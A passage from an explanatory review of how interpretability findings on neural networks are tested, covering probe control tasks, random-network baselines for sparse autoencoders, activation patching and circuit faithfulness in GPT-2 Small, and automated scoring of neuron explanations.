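Part of the difficulty with probes is that they are themselves trained models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore randomised the labels instead of the network. They were testing whether ELMo, an early language model, represented parts of speech, for which their data had 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. These tags did not depend on grammar, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

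They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it could learn almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe of the larger kind did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

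Selectivity can also change conclusions about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), which had suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make individual words easier to identify.

That suggestion also exposes a weakness in the control. Memorising a random tag for "cat" requires recognising "cat", and the probe relies on the network for that. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reads tags by prompting the language model itself. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if the probe alone learned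 the random tags, it should learn them equally well from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's subtraction is still in use. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property, which is a riskier inference than treating low selectivity as a warning.

### Circuits compared with random parts of the same model

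Causal methods can also produce explanations of random networks, as the next section describes. To test circuits, though, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead kept the trained model and compared each proposed circuit with random selections of the model's connections. They measured how well each circuit or random selection reproduced the full model's behaviour on its own.

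The size of the random selection matters a great deal. If a circuit is the part responsible for a behaviour, a random selection should do as well only when it includes the whole circuit. For a circuit of 50 connections, a random selection of 90% of the model's connections has roughly a 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, chance of containing all of them. A circuit can therefore beat random selections of that size, but only if it has few dispensable parts and few substitutes elsewhere in the model.

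Two well-known circuits did significantly better than random selections containing 90% of the model. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the other picks a plausible end year for a war that began in a given year, such as 1732. Two other circuits, one for continuing repeated sequences and one for completing code documentation, beat random selections containing 30% of the model. This is weaker support, because a random 30% of a model is usually badly broken and so much easier to beat.

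### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to label, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. A grader, also a language model, then uses each description to judge where the feature is active. If the grader does well, the feature counts as interpretable.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with those weights randomised in three ways. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random copies of the smallest models did relatively worse.

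The team also ran a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. Scores in this control were close to chance. The random networks must therefore have scored well because each word had a consistent vector, and their features support this. In one untrained network, a feature was active on the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and predict.

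Heap and colleagues show in a simplified case why a random layer would preserve such features. Suppose an activation vector *x* is a sum of a few concepts out of many, written *x* = *Dz*, where *z* has few non-zero entries and the columns of *D* are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed but *z* has not, so the output is still a combination of the same few concepts. Real networks also apply non-linear functions, and in small simulations random networks seemed to make their inputs look even sparser. The team has not determined which effect matters more.

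A different measurement, entropy, did separate trained networks from random ones. For each feature, let *pₜ* be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy, −Σ *pₜ* log *pₜ*, is zero if the feature responds to only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more. In trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and good descriptions. In random networks, it tended to stay low. So the autoencoders did find something in trained networks that they didn't find in random ones, but the average interpretability score didn't show the difference. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Chess concepts such as a fork don't correspond to single input symbols in the way that many concepts in language do.

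Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. Each feature in an autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. The team fixed either the encoders or the decoder directions at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, decoder directions could change during training, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or more, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

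The table gives their results for one autoencoder design at layer 12. Explained variance is the reconstruction score defined earlier for natural language autoencoders. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures its accuracy (chance is 0.5). Causal editing replaces some features with others, such as those for Paris with those for Tokyo, and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

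| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these baseline scores come from the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does that well on all of them. Across the designs, layers and models tested, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

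The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, and fixing the decoder completely lowered it to about 0.56. This suggests that the small permitted movements contributed to the baseline's score.

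The sparse probing result seems more damaging. A dictionary with 73,728 features gives 73,728 chances to find one that correlates with sentiment, so picking the best one and reporting its accuracy is close to the error in the salmon study. Even with the encoder frozen at random values, the best single feature classified sentiment correctly 64% of the time.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on data with a known structure. They made artificial activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs fit the data well, each explaining about 71% of the variance, but all of them missed most of the directions. Three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

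### Choosing what to randomise

An explanation that fails a null test may still be true. The activations of an untrained BERT contain information about the words in a sentence, and a probe can extract it, but it would be a mistake to credit training with that information. Heap and colleagues likewise allow that an autoencoder may be faithfully describing what a random network does, which is mostly to preserve the structure of its input. Image networks also respond to edges before any training, because their architecture processes small patches of neighbouring pixels.

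Passing the test is a low bar, as Méloux and colleagues say. For example, the neuron that helps a translation model choose *el* for "the doctor" would pass, because a random network is unlikely to contain anything that does this reliably. But the finding would pass whether researchers said the neuron detects doctors or men, because the null test compares the trained network with a random one, not the two interpretations with each other.

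The choice of what to randomise determines what a test can rule out. In the place-name experiment, the team kept the trained word vectors, so they tested only the later layers. If they had randomised the vectors too, the trained model would probably have beaten the null by far more, and a reader might have credited the later layers with geographic information that was already in the word vectors. Méloux and colleagues list other options, including randomising a single block of layers and using a copy of the model from partway through training, and ask researchers to report which one they chose.

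*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to check whether its probes detect more than position. The probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy them into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can score from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which tests whether the probe can tell successes from failures when position can't help. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores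 1.

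## Causal tests that change the model's internals

A probe that passes every control in the previous section still shows only that information is present. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which some of the information goes nowhere. The network copies its input *x* to two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₃, and leaves a third, *h*₂, at zero. It then computes its output as

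*y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃

so the output always equals the input. A probe could read the input perfectly from *h*₁, but the output doesn't depend on *h*₁ at all.

A probe can read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, each MLP layer computes 3,072 activations and then compresses them into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of variation in the activations therefore have no effect on the layer's output, and a probe may be reading from those dimensions. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the model's output.

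### Removing a component

The simplest intervention is to switch off a component and see whether the behaviour continues, as Manna and colleagues did with attention heads in translation models. If the behaviour stops, the component was necessary for it, at least under the conditions of the test.

Switching off a component means replacing its activations with other values, because later layers still require an input. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero. But if a neuron's activation is normally between 8 and 10, later layers have adapted to a value of about 9, and a zero may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the information the neuron carries. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, which removes only what varies across those inputs. Resample ablation copies the component's activations from a different input, so the values are ones the network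 produces.

Whether researchers zero a connection or resample it can change the result. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) looked at a small transformer whose workings they knew because a compiler had built it from a program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its connections only for the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information and breaks the program, but resampling replaces the positions with identical ones and changes nothing. The connection therefore appears necessary only when it is zeroed. Miller and colleagues think that neither result is wrong, and that the researcher has to decide whether tracking position is part of the task.

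### Copying in an activation from another input

Activation patching tests whether changing a component's activations can change the model's answer. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", changing this component was sufficient to change the answer, given that the rest of the network was working normally.

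Suppose a network contains two circuits and gets the right answer if either one works. Each circuit is then sufficient but not necessary. If both must work, each is necessary but not sufficient. Miller and colleagues list four tests of a proposed circuit, which differ in what the researcher changes and which input the network receives. An "altered" input is a similar prompt that lacks the information needed for the original answer.

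| Input | Change | Expected result if the circuit is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Remove the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Normal | Remove everything else | The behaviour survives |
| Altered | Copy in the circuit's normal activations | The behaviour returns |
| Altered | Copy in everything else's normal activations | The behaviour stays absent |

The first and last tests concern necessity, and the middle two concern sufficiency. Removing everything else is the stricter test of sufficiency, because the information can then reach the output only through the circuit. If a researcher instead copies the circuit's activations into an otherwise intact model, the information can also spread through connections the hypothesis leaves out.

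### Predicting the result of a swap

If patching a component changes the output, the component matters, but that doesn't show what it represents. A hypothesis about what it represents should predict the new output. Suppose researchers think that a network adds three numbers by computing *a* + *b* first, holding the result in certain activations, and then adding *c*. They run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6, and on a source input, (4, 5, 6), for which *a* + *b* is 9. Then they rerun the base input with those activations replaced by the ones from the source run. If they are right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. An answer of 6 would suggest that those activations don't matter, and 15 would suggest that they hold the whole sum.

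Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted:

IIA = swaps that give the predicted output / all swaps tried

If 90 out of 100 swaps give the predicted number, the score is 90%. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) treat a higher score as a reason to be more confident in using the algorithm to stand in for the network. They write that if the score is 100%, the algorithm is a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed.

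That last condition matters even in the example above. If the location held *b* + *c*, the swap would give 11 + 1 = 12, and if it held *a* + *c*, it would give 10 + 2 = 12. All three hypotheses predict the same answer because each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. Even a thousand swaps like this could produce a perfect score without showing which two numbers the network adds first. A source of (4, 6, 9) would separate the hypotheses, since the predictions would be 13, 16 and 15.

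### Randomising what should not matter

An interchange intervention changes the parts of the model's computation that are relevant under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should change accordingly. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, randomises everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, which should leave the behaviour unchanged.

Under the hypothesis, the activations at the chosen location in the adding network depend only on *a* + *b*. If the researcher replaces the activations there for (1, 2, 3) with those for (0, 3, 8), the answer should still be 6, because *a* + *b* is 3 in both cases. If the location held *b* + *c* instead, the network would answer 1 + 11 = 12. The researcher also replaces activations that have no role in the hypothesis with those from randomly chosen inputs. The researcher repeats this for many inputs and measures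 how much of the network's original performance remains.

A strict version of the test treats every path through the network separately, because a component's output may matter on one path and not on another. Miller and colleagues call causal scrubbing rigorous but often impractical, since the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they don't use it in their own experiments. The test also works only if the hypothesis is specific. A hypothesis that every activation matters in every respect leaves nothing to randomise, so it passes automatically.

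### The indirect-object circuit

In the best-known application of these methods, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of their examples. They measured this preference by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35 to 1.

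The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes what one component sends along chosen paths and leaves its other effects alone. They first looked for attention heads that directly affected the choice of name, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads use this to turn attention away from "John". The "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

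To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran it with every other attention head's output replaced by its average. They computed the averages on sentences with the same grammar but three different names, so that no name was repeated. The circuit kept a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. They call this comparison faithfulness, but Jacovi and Goldberg use the term more broadly. The test compares only outputs, and a circuit could produce an output similar to the model's in a different way.

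They also tested the explanation on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. This is good evidence that repetition matters, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

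GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, but the task remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because success is easy to score and the results can be compared with earlier work on the circuit.

### Why 87% is not the share explained

The 87% score depends heavily on how it is measured, so it is not a reliable measure of how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. Miller and colleagues measured it again in several reasonable ways and got very different numbers. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the scores were substantially higher. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%, which means that the circuit typically scored the right name further above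 the wrong one than the full model did.

Other choices lowered the score, including resample ablation and removing heads at every position in the sentence instead of only at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The order of the arithmetic also mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences before dividing the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives a substantially higher score. One likely reason is that the model's logit difference is close to zero on some sentences. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score for that sentence is 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

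The average also hides errors that cancel out. A circuit that scored 174% on half the sentences and 0% on the rest would average 87% without matching the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread between sentences and recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports some circuit scores far from 1, with a range of 0.07 to 3.48 on a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the model. The score measures how strongly the circuit produces the behaviour relative to the full model, after a particular kind of removal. It can't be the share of the behaviour that the circuit explains, because that share couldn't exceed 100%.

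Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, if the hypothesis is about connections, the test should remove connections. For others, Miller and colleagues say that the choice defines the task. To include the mechanism by which GPT-2 decides that a name should come next, they would use zero ablation. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, because this is true of every sentence in the average.

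### Backup components

Wang and colleagues also removed all the name mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest direct effect in favour of the right name, because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effect and named them backup name movers. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, but others had been doing something different.

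Removing the name movers had little effect because other heads compensated, so anyone who relied on removal alone would have concluded that the name movers were unimportant. Path patching gave a different answer because it measured each head's direct effect on the output without letting other heads respond. The name movers contribute much of the result in normal operation, but the model can produce it without them.

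Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout causes the backup behaviour, but they did not test this. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which favours networks with backup parts. The problem does not seem confined to GPT-2 Small, since Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues that found similar behaviour in large language models.

Redundancy can also make an incomplete circuit look good. If a model has two parallel mechanisms, a circuit with only one of them may reproduce its output perfectly. Wang and colleagues tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether both got worse by the same amount. The two differed little when the researchers removed random heads or a whole group, such as the name movers. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the gap reached 3.09, almost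 as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The full model therefore had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked, and the researchers say their circuit failed this test.

### Patching along a direction

Whole heads and layers are often too coarse, because researchers expect many features to correspond to directions in the space of activations. To patch a direction **v** of length one, they use

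**h**_new = **h**_base + ((**h**_source − **h**_base) · **v**) **v**

which gives the base activations the source's value along **v** and leaves everything perpendicular to **v** unchanged. A method called distributed alignment search finds **v** by training. It adjusts the direction until swaps along it produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts.

Makelov and colleagues showed that this search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use. In their tiny network, an input of 1 gives the hidden activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second into the first along **v** = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂. The activations differ by 4 on *h*₁ and by 0 on *h*₂, so the patch adds 2 to each, giving (3, 2, 1). The network's output, 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had changed the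 input from 1 to 5.

This direction represents the input perfectly by the standard of interchange interventions, but the network never uses it that way. On every real input, *h*₁ has no effect and *h*₂ is zero. The patch used the variation in *h*₁ to turn on *h*₂, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

They found something similar in GPT-2 Small when they searched for the direction that determines which of the two names the name movers avoid. In an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had not found important, patching the best direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer.

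A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's average preference. Patching only the part that affects the name movers still reduced the difference by 127.5%. But Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the layer learned anything about names.

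In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and see these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They first argue that the check would reject even *h*₃, which plainly carries the input. Part of the *h*₃ direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × −0.4 + 0.8 = 0. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

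This argument is flawed because the figure of 1.8 comes from using a vector shorter than one in a formula that requires a length of exactly one. When the vector is rescaled, the output is 5 and *h*₃ passes. But the mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂ also gives 5 when treated the same way, so the check can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. The output is a single number, and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

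Wu and colleagues object more strongly to the GPT-2 result, in which swaps along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any structure. They note that a drop in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would reduce the logit difference by about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that moves the preference halfway matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

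The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about the model. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found that the MLP layer holds almost no information about the order of the names, while a direction in the residual stream scored about 70%. The MLP direction would mislead someone who wants to know how GPT-2 normally does the task, whether or not we call it an illusion.

### Mappings that can fit any network

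Assuming that a network keeps a variable along a straight direction is fairly restrictive. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search allows only a linear mapping, in effect a rotation of the activation space, but the general theory, causal abstraction, doesn't require the mapping to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction.

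Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, provided there is no limit on the complexity of the mapping. The proof requires, among other things, that each layer preserve enough information to tell every input apart and be able to lead to every possible output. The researchers consider these conditions reasonable for language models.

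If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variables itself and put each one in a separate coordinate. After a swap, it can convert the result back into whatever activations will make the network give the predicted answer. The test then reveals little about how the network computes its answer, because the mapping has carried out the algorithm.

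In practice, they could find such mappings even for networks that can't do the task. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights against a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task that first determines the order of the names. They trained an invertible neural network as the mapping, and it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. The two smallest models hadn't learned the task by the end of training, and they aligned with the algorithm less well then than when their weights were random. In the largest model, an eight-layer mapping was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

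This causal test has the same problem that Hewitt and Liang found with powerful probes. Sutter and colleagues make this comparison and note that the debate about probes was never settled. In their experiments, linear mappings gave more sensible scores, which roughly followed the model's own accuracy. But requiring linear mappings assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, and there is evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly.

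Testing on new inputs catches some failures, but not all. The flexible mapping scored low when the test sentences used different names from those in training. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that a mapping learned from limited data will work on other inputs. However, the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues tested still had its misleading effect with new names, objects and sentence templates.

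### What a causal claim assumes

All these experiments are causal, but they support different claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. At the first level, a probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse. At the second, changing the activations makes refusals more or less frequent. This shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack.

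The third level concerns a single case, such as whether a certain change to the model's activations would have made it refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Joshi and colleagues put claims of necessity at this level and consider them very difficult to verify. That seems too pessimistic when the change is fully specified, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the change in place, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. Removing GPT-2's name movers does far more damage if the backup heads are prevented from responding, and the prompt alone doesn't determine which version of the question is the right one.

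In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Common examples were saying that a model "encodes" something, or calling a set of components "the circuit" when other sets might do the same job (a later section discusses such cases). They classified claims mainly by their verbs, and they attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable results.

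In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want interpretability researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists usually do. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components must account for all the causal routes, the patch must not activate a dormant route, and the measurement must capture the behaviour of interest. Backup heads violate the first assumption, the mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂ violates the second, and an average that hides large errors in both directions casts doubt on the third.

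Lin and Liu report two audits of published work. In the first, one person read ten papers and found that none had a section setting out its assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so to some extent. In the second, two people read 30 papers and found that none had a section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers relied on scores in the same way, depending on how the auditors settled disagreements.

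The second audit is weaker than its size suggests. The two people saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, and an abstract would not contain a section on assumptions even if the paper had one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The first audit seems unfair to Wang and colleagues. It records no test that could have falsified their claim, and Lin and Liu say the paper never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, devised a completeness test because of them, and reported that their circuit failed it. They didn't put their assumptions in a numbered list, but that is a much smaller fault than failing to test the claim.

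A list would still have helped readers of the 87% figure. Lin and Liu ask authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, give the reasons for each assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the indirect-object circuit, a claim that met this standard might be that 26 attention heads keep 87% of GPT-2 Small's average preference for the right name when the MLP layers are left intact and the other heads are fixed at their averages over sentences with three different names. The claim would also have to include the fact that the model can do the task in other ways when some of those heads are missing.

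## Scoring an explanation by the predictions it supports

The claim about GPT-2's 26 heads is specific enough to be falsifiable. If another team repeated the measurement and the heads kept only 30% of the preference, the claim would be wrong. "Attention heads are important for tracking names" is less likely to be proved wrong but also less useful, because nobody has said what result would refute it.

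Even a falsifiable explanation gains little support from fitting the data it was written to explain. Suppose a researcher reads ten sentences that activate a neuron and labels it "legal disputes". The label fits all ten, but she would have chosen a different one if it hadn't. She then uses the label to predict whether the neuron will be active on each of twenty new sentences. If the label were worthless and her predictions were no better than coin tosses, she would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts.

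Old sentences work as well as new ones if she had never looked at them, because she couldn't have adjusted the label to suit them. But they have to be sentences on which a wrong label would fail, which rules out sentences about male doctors in the doctor example.

### Hypotheses that could fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt complained that much of the field relied on intuition and rarely stated a hypothesis that could fail. A vivid picture of what a neuron responds to gives people a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not the picture is accurate. In one of their examples, a neuron responds most to images of random noise, but a method meant to generate its ideal input may produce a plain grey square.

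They also show how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages. The claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions is untestable, because nobody has said what being the foundation involves. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they could exist and do nothing. A better prediction is that removing them will make the network less accurate. The strongest version specifies where accuracy will fall and by how much. For example, removing neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, in which case removing those directions should reduce accuracy more.

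Morcos and Leavitt say that this last version separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems wrong, because both of its experiments remove something, and they explain in the same paper that removing single neurons can't show sufficiency.

Some popular ideas had already done poorly in tests like these. Researchers had found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a language model, but Morcos and Leavitt cite later work in which removing it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. Morcos and Leavitt themselves trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond mainly to one class of input. Suppressing these neurons did little harm to the networks' performance and sometimes improved it.

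### Predicting activations from a label

Three years later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the testing of neuron labels at OpenAI. GPT-4 first reads excerpts of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what activates it. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and a set of excerpts, and predicts the activation on every token. This second step is called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *p*ₜ and the true ones *a*ₜ:

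*r* = Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*p*ₜ − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)² × Σ(*p*ₜ − *p̄*)²)

The sums run over all tokens in all the excerpts, and *ā* and *p̄* are the means. Suppose a neuron's activations on "the red car stopped" are 0, 8, 0 and 0. If the explanation is "colours", the simulator might predict 0, 4, 0 and 0, which scores a perfect 1 because correlation ignores scale. If the explanation is "colours and vehicles", it might predict 0, 4, 4 and 0, which scores 0.58.

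OpenAI's announcement under the same title reports results for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation and might fail on other kinds of text. A neuron that is active on full stops, for example, could be counting sentences or signalling that the next word needs a capital letter.

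The choice of excerpts is a weak point. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that each score rested on ten excerpts, five from among those that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation says "2000 and 2001". The error will show up only if an excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five random ones will is

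1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The top five may add a little to this, since texts that mention 2000 often also mention 2001. Still, the explanation will usually get a perfect score even though half of its predictions are false.

Huang and colleagues therefore built excerpts from the explanations. They sampled 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, had a language model list words that each explanation covered, and put those words into sentences. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases where they should have been if the explanations were correct. The team also searched a large body of text for whatever activated each neuron, and the explanations covered only 50% of what they found. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

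They also tested whether the neurons have the causal role that their explanations suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ran these swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, using the neurons with the best-scoring explanations for each concept. On most tasks, this had about the same effect as swapping the same number of random neurons. The effect was larger for numbers, but even there the team got much larger effects by ignoring the explanations and choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words.

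This standard is stricter than the one OpenAI claimed to meet, since its explanations covered only what activates a neuron. But anyone who used the labels to choose which neurons to edit would usually have done no better than chance.

### Detection and fuzzing

A typical feature in a sparse autoencoder is inactive on almost all text, so most of the work in testing its label is telling active cases from inactive ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ask the scoring model for a yes or no instead of a number. In detection, the model reads the explanation and an excerpt and says whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are marked, and the model says whether the marks are on the tokens that the explanation describes. One common score for both is balanced accuracy:

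BA = ½ (share of active excerpts answered "yes" + share of inactive excerpts answered "no")

Guessing scores 0.5. The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might be active on the word "the" only in legal contracts, while its explanation is just "the word 'the'". This explanation will do well at fuzzing, where the scoring model only has to check whether the marked word is "the". It will fail at detection, because nearly every excerpt contains the word.

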